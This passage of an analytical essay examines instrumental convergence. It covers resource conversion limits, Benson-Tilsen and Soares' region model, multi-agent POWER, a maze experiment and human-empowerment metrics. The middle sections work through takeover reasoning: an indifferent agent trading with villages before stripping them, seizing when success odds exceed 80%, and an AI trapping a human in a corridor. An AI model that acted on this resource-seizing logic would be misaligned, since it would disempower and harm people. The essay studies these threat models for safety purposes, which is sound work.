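In general, an agent that moves a resource or changes its form gets less than it started with. *A mathematical theory of resources* measures this with a conversion rate. Coecke and colleagues define the rate from $a$ to $b$ as

$$R(a\to b)=\sup\left\{\frac{m}{n}\;:\; n\text{ copies of }a\text{ can become }m\text{ copies of }b\right\},$$

which is the most copies of $b$ that one can get per copy of $a$ when converting in bulk. Bulk matters because small conversions may be impossible. A furnace that works only when full can turn a hundred loads of ore into metal but can't turn one load into anything.

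An upper limit on the rate comes from any measure $M$ that adds up across resources and that no conversion can increase. If $M(b)$ is positive,

$$R(a\to b)\le\frac{M(a)}{M(b)}.$$

For example, take $M$ to be free energy. If a can of fuel holds ten times as much as a battery, nobody can charge more than ten batteries from one can, however good the generator. Fritz also shows that if all rates are finite, converting $a$ into $b$ and back can't leave anyone with more than they started with:

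$$R(a\to b)\,R(b\to a)\le 1.$$

Losses change Omohundro's resource balance principle, which tells an agent to move a resource between uses until another unit would add the same expected utility in each. Suppose that one unit of electricity makes 0.7 units of hydrogen, and one unit of hydrogen makes 0.5 units of electricity. (The numbers are invented.) Let $e$ and $h$ be what another unit of each would add to the agent's expected utility. Converting electricity into hydrogen pays only if $0.7h>e$, and converting back pays only if $0.5e>h$. If

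$$0.7\le\frac{e}{h}\le 2,$$

the agent should leave both alone. The principle then gives a range instead of an equation, and the greater the losses, the wider the range.

Catalysts, such as the chainsaw in the bridge example, enable a conversion without being used up. A catalyst can raise a conversion rate from zero, but it can't break the limit set by $M$, because its own contribution to $M$ is the same before and after the conversion. A better generator may get an agent closer to the limit of ten batteries per can, but not past it.

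Fritz's theory also has a version of an all-purpose resource. A pair of resources, $g_+$ and $g_-$, is universal if for every resource $x$ there is some number $n$ such that $n$ copies of $g_+$ can become $x$ plus $n$ copies of $g_-$, which produces $x$, and $x$ plus $n$ copies of $g_+$ can become $n$ copies of $g_-$, which gets rid of it.

Chemistry has no such pair if every atom has to be accounted for. If turning $g_+$ into $g_-$ frees carbon atoms, the pair can't produce pure hydrogen. If it doesn't, the pair can't produce soot. An agent that can throw leftovers away needs only a mixture of all the elements and a way to carry out the necessary reactions, but it still can't make up for a shortage of copper with iron. Bostrom's claim that mature technology could turn matter into almost anything therefore holds only if there is a supply of every element involved, or if the technology can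 change one element into another.

The same work explains why a single number usually can't represent how much an agent has. A number can determine which resources are convertible into which only if, for any two resources, at least one can be converted into the other. Timber and nails don't meet this condition, because neither can be turned into the other. As long as prices hold, a market solves this problem by letting an agent sell timber and buy nails, but an agent that takes its materials directly from the ground doesn't have that option.

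### Energy from a square meter of land

Coecke and colleagues prove that if resources behave like quantities, one copy of something can become two only if it can be made from nothing. The "cheap lunches" in the region model are consistent with this rule. An agent can put in a handsaw and get back the handsaw and some timber because the timber comes from trees that were already part of the region's state. Whether a region offers a surplus therefore depends on what it contains and on the resources needed to extract it.

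To show that Earth does offer one, Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite two rough figures from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. Each square meter of land receives on the order of $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day, and its plants and other living matter store another $10^8$ joules of chemical energy on average. The stored energy equals only about ten days of sunlight. Both figures describe the energy present before an agent collects or converts any of it.

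The net gain from burning the living matter is

$$\eta E-C,$$

where $E$ is the stored energy, $\eta$ the fraction that the agent can turn into useful work, and $C$ the work spent on cutting, hauling and drying. Suppose $\eta$ is 30%. The agent then gets $3\times10^7$ joules per square meter, so the project pays only if $C$ is lower than that. It also pays only once, unless the agent waits for the plants to grow back.

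Sunlight takes longer to pay off but yields much more. Suppose a solar panel turns 20% of it into electricity, costs $2\times10^9$ joules per square meter to make and install, and lasts 20 years:

| | Burning the living matter | Solar panel |
|---|---|---|
| Useful energy | $3\times10^7$ joules, once | $2\times10^6$ joules a day |
| Cost | $C$ | $2\times10^9$ joules |
| Time to recover the cost | Immediately, if $C$ is low enough | 1,000 days |
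| Net gain after 20 years | At most $3\times10^7$ joules | About $1.3\times10^{10}$ joules |

On these assumptions, the panel yields at least 400 times as much energy as the plants. An agent that wanted energy would mainly want the land, and the plants would be in the way. It might still burn them first, because making one square meter of panel would take the energy from burning the living matter on about 67 square meters. The gap is large enough that the agent would still mainly want the land even if its panels were much worse.

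Benson-Tilsen and Soares also point to how readily humans have obtained a surplus from the biosphere. This is good evidence that some parts of it yield a surplus, but weaker evidence that all of it does, since people tend to start with whatever is easiest to reach.

Whether it is worth converting a resource also depends on what else the agent could do with the same equipment. In the region model, machines need never wear out and there is no deadline, so an agent can strip the asteroid belt first and Earth afterwards with the same harvester. If a harvester instead wears out after 1,000 jobs, and each job yields 5 units of energy in the asteroid belt and 1 unit on Earth, the agent will send every harvester to the belt as long as there is work there.

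This only postpones the harvest on Earth. Once the belt has run out, a new harvester can collect 1,000 units on Earth, and the agent will build one if it takes fewer units than that to build. Earth is left alone permanently only if a harvester takes more units to build than it can collect, or if the agent runs out of time or of some input it can't replace. Tipler's argument from abundance is therefore stronger if something other than energy is scarce.

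### What the models can encode

The two kinds of model can represent most of these physical limits, but the additions affect how much their theorems show:

| Feature | Region model | MDP | Effect on the theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity that an agent can't store | Tokens for machines, which come back after each step | Part of the state | None |
| Complementary inputs | Sets of tokens that permit an action | Part of the transitions | Extra units of one input may not count as more options |
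| Decay | Missing for the pool; needs a new rule | Part of the transitions | Region theorems can survive; matching options in an MDP becomes harder |
| Transport | Separate tokens for each place, and a region for each route | Location is part of the state | Resources from distant regions may not satisfy Theorem 2 |
| Purity and conversion losses | Separate tokens for each form | Part of the states and transitions | Most conversions are not cheap lunches |
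| Irreversible use | Regions keep the tokens | Part of the transitions | Finite stocks count for little if the agent is patient |
| Computing needed to plan | Only the ad hoc version, which lets the agent act more often | Missing from POWER | Would need a different kind of agent |

The region model handles decay poorly. A modeller could keep milk in a region called "fridge", whose state records how fresh the milk is. But an unallocated token never changes, so the agent could stop the milk from spoiling by taking it out of the fridge. It would be better to add a rule that removes each token from the pool on its own expiry date. An agent with extra tokens would still have at least as many of each kind after the removal as it would have had without them, so the argument that extra resources never hurt would hold, as would the proofs about cheap lunches. The argument fails if tokens can damage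 each other, for example if a leaking drum of acid ruins whatever is stored beside it.

Including transport makes the model larger but doesn't make the theorems false. If an agent can have up to 100 units of fuel in any of ten places, the modeller needs 1,000 tokens instead of 100. If the agent gets fuel from a lunch in a distant region, it can't use that fuel at home until it has acted in another region that represents the route. Theorem 2 allows for this because the plan for the other regions can include the journey, but the modeller has to show that the plan still produces a net gain after losses on the way.

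An MDP can represent physical limits on conversion without new rules, since a state can record where everything is and how worn it is. But comparing options is harder, because most of Turner and colleagues' results require the options to match step by step, and a delivery that takes one step longer can break the match. The results about long-run average reward don't depend on such delays, so they may seem better suited to physical resources.

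However, those results also give no weight to any stock that runs out. Suppose an agent burns one unit of fuel at each step to stay in a state it likes, and falls into a dead end when the fuel is gone. With ten units, the steps before the dead end make up 65% of the total weight in POWER if the discount factor is 0.9, 10% if it is 0.99 and 1% if it is 0.999. As the discount factor approaches 1, this share approaches zero, so fuel that the agent only burns to stay in that state is worth nothing to it in the limit.

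Turner and colleagues' conjecture is about very patient agents. Such agents gain from a finite stock only if they can turn it into something that lasts, such as access to a better place to settle. They also gain from a source that keeps producing, such as solar panels that yield enough energy to replace each panel when it wears out, provided the agents can recover the materials.

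## Several agents competing for the same resources

Physical limits constrain even an agent that is alone. When others want the same fuel or land, the agent's options also depend on what they do, and on whether it can get more by dealing with them or by taking what they have. The region model represents these others only as part of how a region behaves. For example, a village is a region whose state includes its houses, its stores and how the villagers react when someone offers them coins or breaks down a door.

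### Trading and taking

Besides Tipler's argument from abundance, Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to answer two writers who expect powerful machines to cooperate with people. Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are also convergent instrumental goals, so intelligent systems would have to become ethical. Hall made a similar argument in 2007, based on the gains from trade and comparative advantage.

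Comparative advantage explains why an agent can gain from trade even if it is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 circuit boards or do 50 repairs, while a person can make one board or do two repairs. In the time each takes to do one repair, the machine could make two boards and the person only half a board. If the machine gives the person one board per repair, both gain, and the machine ends up two boards ahead for every hour the person works.

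This calculation compares only trading with not trading, but the machine might also be able to take the person's workshop and electricity. If it could use them to make 20 boards an hour, it would gain ten times as much by taking them as by trading, before subtracting whatever it lost in taking them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to Hall and Waser along these lines. In their model, an agent that is indifferent to the region where people live does whatever gets it the most resources from that region, so it trades only while trade yields more than taking. They grant that trade may well be the easiest way to get resources from people if the agent isn't much more powerful than all of humanity combined. An agent with what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage" might instead fill the region with robotic laboratories, harming the biosphere, and no one could prevent it.

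This prediction follows from the assumption that the agent always picks the best available plan, together with the modeller's choice of which actions are available and what they return. The theorems about cheap lunches don't establish it. They show only that the agent takes a non-null action, one that brings in new tokens, and buying timber and stealing it both qualify.

An indifferent agent could also trade with a village first and strip it later. Suppose the two can trade for 50 steps, each of which leaves the agent 6 tokens better off, and that stripping the village would bring in 100 tokens. If the agent strips the village at once, it gets 100 tokens. If it trades for 50 steps first, it gets 400. The original model has no deadline and counts only the final state, so an agent with a use for all these tokens would trade until the village had nothing left to sell, and then strip it. The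 paper doesn't discuss this case, but it follows from the paper's definitions.

### When taking might fail

Real villagers might see this coming, and a real agent couldn't be sure of beating them. Suppose trade would bring an agent 40 tokens in total, a successful seizure would bring 100, and a failed one would cost 200. If every token is worth the same to the agent and its chance of success is $p$, it should try to seize the village only if

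$$100p-200(1-p)>40,$$

which means that $p$ must be above 80%. In the region model, the agent knows how every plan will turn out, so $p$ is always 0 or 1. The agent never trades out of caution, although caution may be the main reason for a real agent to do so.

The model also limits retaliation to the village that was robbed. That village's state can record the theft, so its people can refuse to deal with the thief ever again, but people in the next village can't react to the news. Suppose people in ten such villages would all stop trading with a known thief. An agent that could rob only one village at a time would gain 100 tokens from its first robbery and lose 360 tokens' worth of trade with the other nine villages. It would do better to keep trading, at least while most of that trade still lay ahead. To represent this, the modeller would again have to merge the regions.

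Reputation wouldn't protect the villages from an agent that could rob all ten at once and gain 1,000 tokens instead of 400. The modeller decides whether any set of tokens makes this possible, so a decisive strategic advantage is an assumption of the model. The theorems don't indicate how likely a real system is to get one.

The villagers also follow a fixed rule, so they can't choose their defences based on the agent's plans, as an equally capable opponent would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that the reflective oracle framework might help to analyse similarly powerful agents that compete over resources. Until someone does that, their argument is strongest for an agent that is far more powerful than everyone else. Hall's and Waser's arguments are more plausible for agents that can still harm each other, so the two sides disagree more about how unequal the parties will be than about incentives.

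### Rivalry over water and rivalry over power

Taking a resource doesn't always leave others with fewer options. Suppose two farmers share a stream that carries 10 units of water a day. The upstream farmer takes some of the water and the rest flows on to the downstream farmer. The upstream farmer can leave the field empty or plant one of ten crops, which need from 1 to 10 units a day. The downstream farmer has a smaller field and can leave it empty or plant one of four crops, which need from 1 to 4 units. Each farmer chooses once, as in the shop example, and cares only about what grows in their own field. If rewards are independent and uniform, the result is:

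| Units taken upstream | Units left | Upstream options | Downstream options | Upstream POWER | Downstream POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The first six units add 0.38 to the upstream farmer's POWER and don't reduce the downstream farmer's, because four units are enough for any of the downstream crops. The next three units add only 0.03 to the upstream farmer's POWER but remove three of the five downstream options. Although the water is always rivalrous, since no unit can irrigate both fields, the farmers' power becomes rivalrous only when the upstream farmer takes water that the downstream farmer could have used.

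Tipler's argument from abundance holds for the first six units, but it fails if the upstream farmer wants the crop that needs all ten units, no matter how little that crop adds on average over all goals.

Tarsney gives an example in which power isn't rivalrous at all. A group of people ordering a pizza together all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them can therefore bring about any outcome with certainty, so they all have absolute power at once. The pizza itself is still rivalrous, because two people can't eat the same slice.

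The example works because each person's power depends on what the others would do if that person alone spoke up. If one insisted on olives and another insisted on none, they couldn't both succeed. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because one of them can secure an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. An agent that seeks power will then also try, to some extent, to disempower others. Tarsney leaves open exactly when this happens, as Turner and colleagues do for POWER.

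### POWER in games

The original definition of POWER has only one agent. Stavrianos (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised, extends it to Bayesian games. In such a game, each player learns their own goal, knows how likely the various combinations of goals are, and chooses an action at the same time as everyone else. Let $\sigma$ be the list of all players' strategies, $t_i$ the goal of player $i$, and $r_i$ that player's reward. The player's POWER is the most they could get on average by responding as well as possible to what the others are doing:

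$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(t_i,a_i,a_{-i})\big]\Big].$$

Here $a_i$ is the player's own action and $a_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's. The inner average covers the others' goals and any random choices they make. A team member has high POWER if the others carry out every request, and low POWER if they sabotage everything. Turner first considered assuming that everyone else would always choose the actions worst for the player, but that would have made people with helpful colleagues look as weak as people with hostile ones.

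The main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number $c$. In these games,

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}_i(\sigma)\ge c,$$

and the two sides are equal exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that every player is already responding as well as possible to the others. The proof is short. What players could get is at least what they actually get, and what they actually get adds up to $c$.

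For example, suppose one player hides a coin in their left or right hand and another guesses which. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0, so $c$ is 1. If the first player always hides the coin in the left hand and the second always guesses the right hand, the first player wins every round and has a POWER of 1. But the second player also has a POWER of 1, because they could win every round by guessing the left hand instead. The total is 2. If both players choose a hand at random with equal probability, each has a POWER of ½ and the total falls to 1.

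A player who stops making mistakes gains no POWER, since POWER already assumes the best response, but opponents can no longer exploit those mistakes. Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get better at pursuing their goals. The theorem shows this only for constant-sum games, in which the players' interests are completely opposed from the start. A fixed supply of resources isn't enough to make a game constant-sum. The two farmers always share ten units of water, but their combined POWER is 1.33 if the upstream farmer takes none, 1.71 if that farmer takes six and 1.42 if that farmer takes all ten.

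At the other extreme, all players want the same thing. Stavrianos suspects that each player then has as much POWER as they could have in the best case. Reaching that level requires good coordination as well as shared goals. Suppose two players each get 1 if both press a left button, ½ if both press a right button, and nothing if they press different ones. If both habitually press right, neither can get more than ½ by switching alone. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), a follow-up, treats the two extremes as limiting cases of a hypothesized, more general link between how aligned players are and how scarce POWER is.

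This definition also leaves out the power to commit oneself. In a comment on the post, Turner gives the example of two drivers heading straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who is known to have torn off the steering wheel forces the other to give way. Threats of retaliation against a thief work similarly, but the definition can't show what a player gains by making one, because it treats everyone else's strategy as fixed.

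### Two agents in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, Harris and Suo (2022) measured POWER for two agents in a small maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. Each agent can occupy any of the maze's 31 cells, which gives 961 pairs of positions. Harris and Suo first worked out the human's best policy for each of many random goals while the AI moved at random. They then held those policies fixed and worked out the AI's best responses to them. They chose this order because they expect powerful AIs to learn so much faster than people that human policies will seem fixed by comparison.

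The two agents' goals were statistically independent. For each pair of positions, Harris and Suo calculated both agents' POWER and then measured how the two were correlated. A negative correlation means that positions with high POWER for one agent tend to have low POWER for the other. They ran the experiment with short-sighted and far-sighted agents, and with and without a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell:

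| Discount factor | Correlation if agents can share a cell | Correlation if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, which Harris and Suo call instrumental misalignment by default. In an earlier experiment on an open nine-cell grid, the correlation was about −0.5, and it reached zero only when the agents' rewards had a correlation of about 0.2. That threshold depends strongly on how one mixes shared goals with unrelated ones.

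The correlation is negative even when the agents can share cells, which is surprising because they then can't block or take anything from each other. A possible explanation, given in a footnote, is that each reward depends on where both agents are, so the human faces a completely different set of rewards whenever the AI moves.

This alone can make the human worse off when the AI has more options. Suppose the human has two possible moves and cares only about the next step. If the AI must stay where it is, each move leads to one known reward, and the better of the two averages 0.67. If the AI might end up in either of two cells, each move leads to a gamble between two rewards, and the better gamble averages 0.62. The human does worse because the future is harder to predict, the same effect as in Gallow's bias against leaving things to chance. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own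 cell, neither agent's POWER would depend on the other's position, and the correlation would be zero. The figures in the first column are therefore weak evidence that agents compete for resources by default.

The rule against sharing a cell introduces real rivalry for space. For short-sighted agents, it weakens the negative correlation, because both agents have less POWER when they are next to each other and so share a reason to keep apart. In one position, with the AI next to the human in a corridor, the human's POWER was 0.680 without the rule and 0.640 with it, because the rule let the AI block the way.

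For far-sighted agents, the rule makes the correlation more negative. The AI's POWER is highest when the human is in a dead-end corridor and the AI is close enough to trap it there. The option to trap the human starts to matter fairly abruptly at some discount factor above 0.9. The AI gains from occupying a single cell only because doing so keeps the human in.

The human in these experiments never adapts, though, so its POWER measures how well its old policies do against an AI they weren't designed for. In Stavrianos's definition, by contrast, every player can respond. A human who could learn might stay out of the corridor. Harris and Suo acknowledge that they rely on individual examples instead of a systematic study, and that their assumption about how the AI behaves during the human's training affected the results fairly strongly.

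### Measuring how much power people have

POWER isn't ideal for measuring what other agents do to people. An agent stuck in a dead end has a POWER of ½ under uniform rewards, although it can't influence anything. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which is about people who rely on an AI's advice, proposes four conditions for a measure of power in that setting:

- It doesn't depend on a probability distribution over goals.
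- It reflects a person's ability to change what happens and ignores how good the available outcomes already are.
- The AI's power is zero if its messages have no effect, and equals that of an agent acting directly if the person always follows them.
- Subtraction gives a single number for the power someone has lost.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take a different approach, based on counting the goals that a person can attain. A goal $g$ is a set of states the person might want to bring about, and $C_g$ is the probability that they would succeed, discounted for delay. The person's power in bits is

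$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, and the authors suggest 2. Someone who can attain any one of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits, so a person with only one attainable goal has none. Choosing between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. With $\zeta=2$, choosing between two coin tosses, each of which decides between two different outcomes, is worth 0 bits. The formula thus favours reliable options over a larger number of uncertain ones.

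The probabilities account for what everyone else, including the AI, is likely to do. They also depend on how the person would behave, so an option the person would never discover adds nothing to their power.

Heitzig and Potham want an AI to promote human power as its objective, which requires combining many people's power into one number. Their formula is

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $h$ runs over the people and a higher $\xi$ gives more weight to the least powerful. With $\xi=1$ and no delays, the two farmers come out as follows:

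| Units taken upstream | Upstream power, bits | Downstream power, bits | Combined $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0 | −0.1 |

$P$ is highest when the upstream farmer takes six units, the most that farmer can take without removing any downstream options. If the upstream farmer were an AI, only the downstream farmer would count, because $P$ includes only people. Leaving four units would be as good as leaving all ten. An AI with this objective could therefore acquire a great deal, provided it didn't reduce what people could do now or later.

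In an earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the AI assumes that people plan for the worst action it hasn't ruled out. A downstream farmer who expected to get no water might leave the field empty even if the stream usually had plenty. The AI could increase that farmer's power by committing never to take more than six units. This objective gives the AI a reason to make such a promise, whereas the indifferent agent in the region model would promise only if that got it more resources.

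The measure doesn't require a probability distribution over goals, but it depends on how the modeler divides outcomes into goals. If the modeler counted ten varieties of the most water-hungry downstream crop as separate goals, the downstream farmer's power would rise from 2.3 to 3.8 bits without any change in the field. Dreamland raises the same difficulty for POWER. The 2025 version advises against treating each individual state as a goal, partly because the measure would then behave badly when someone refines the model.

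Helping one person can also reduce another person's power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) compares an AI assistant with a reference assistant and divides the effect on a bystander into two parts. The first is the empowerment the bystander loses because the assistant more often takes actions that reduce it by at least a set amount. The second is the net gain from everything else the assistant does differently. The bystander is worse off if the loss exceeds the gain. For example, an assistant that takes a seventh unit of water for the upstream farmer leaves the downstream farmer one unit short. If it also repairs a leak, returning two units to the stream, the downstream farmer can still plant any of the four crops.
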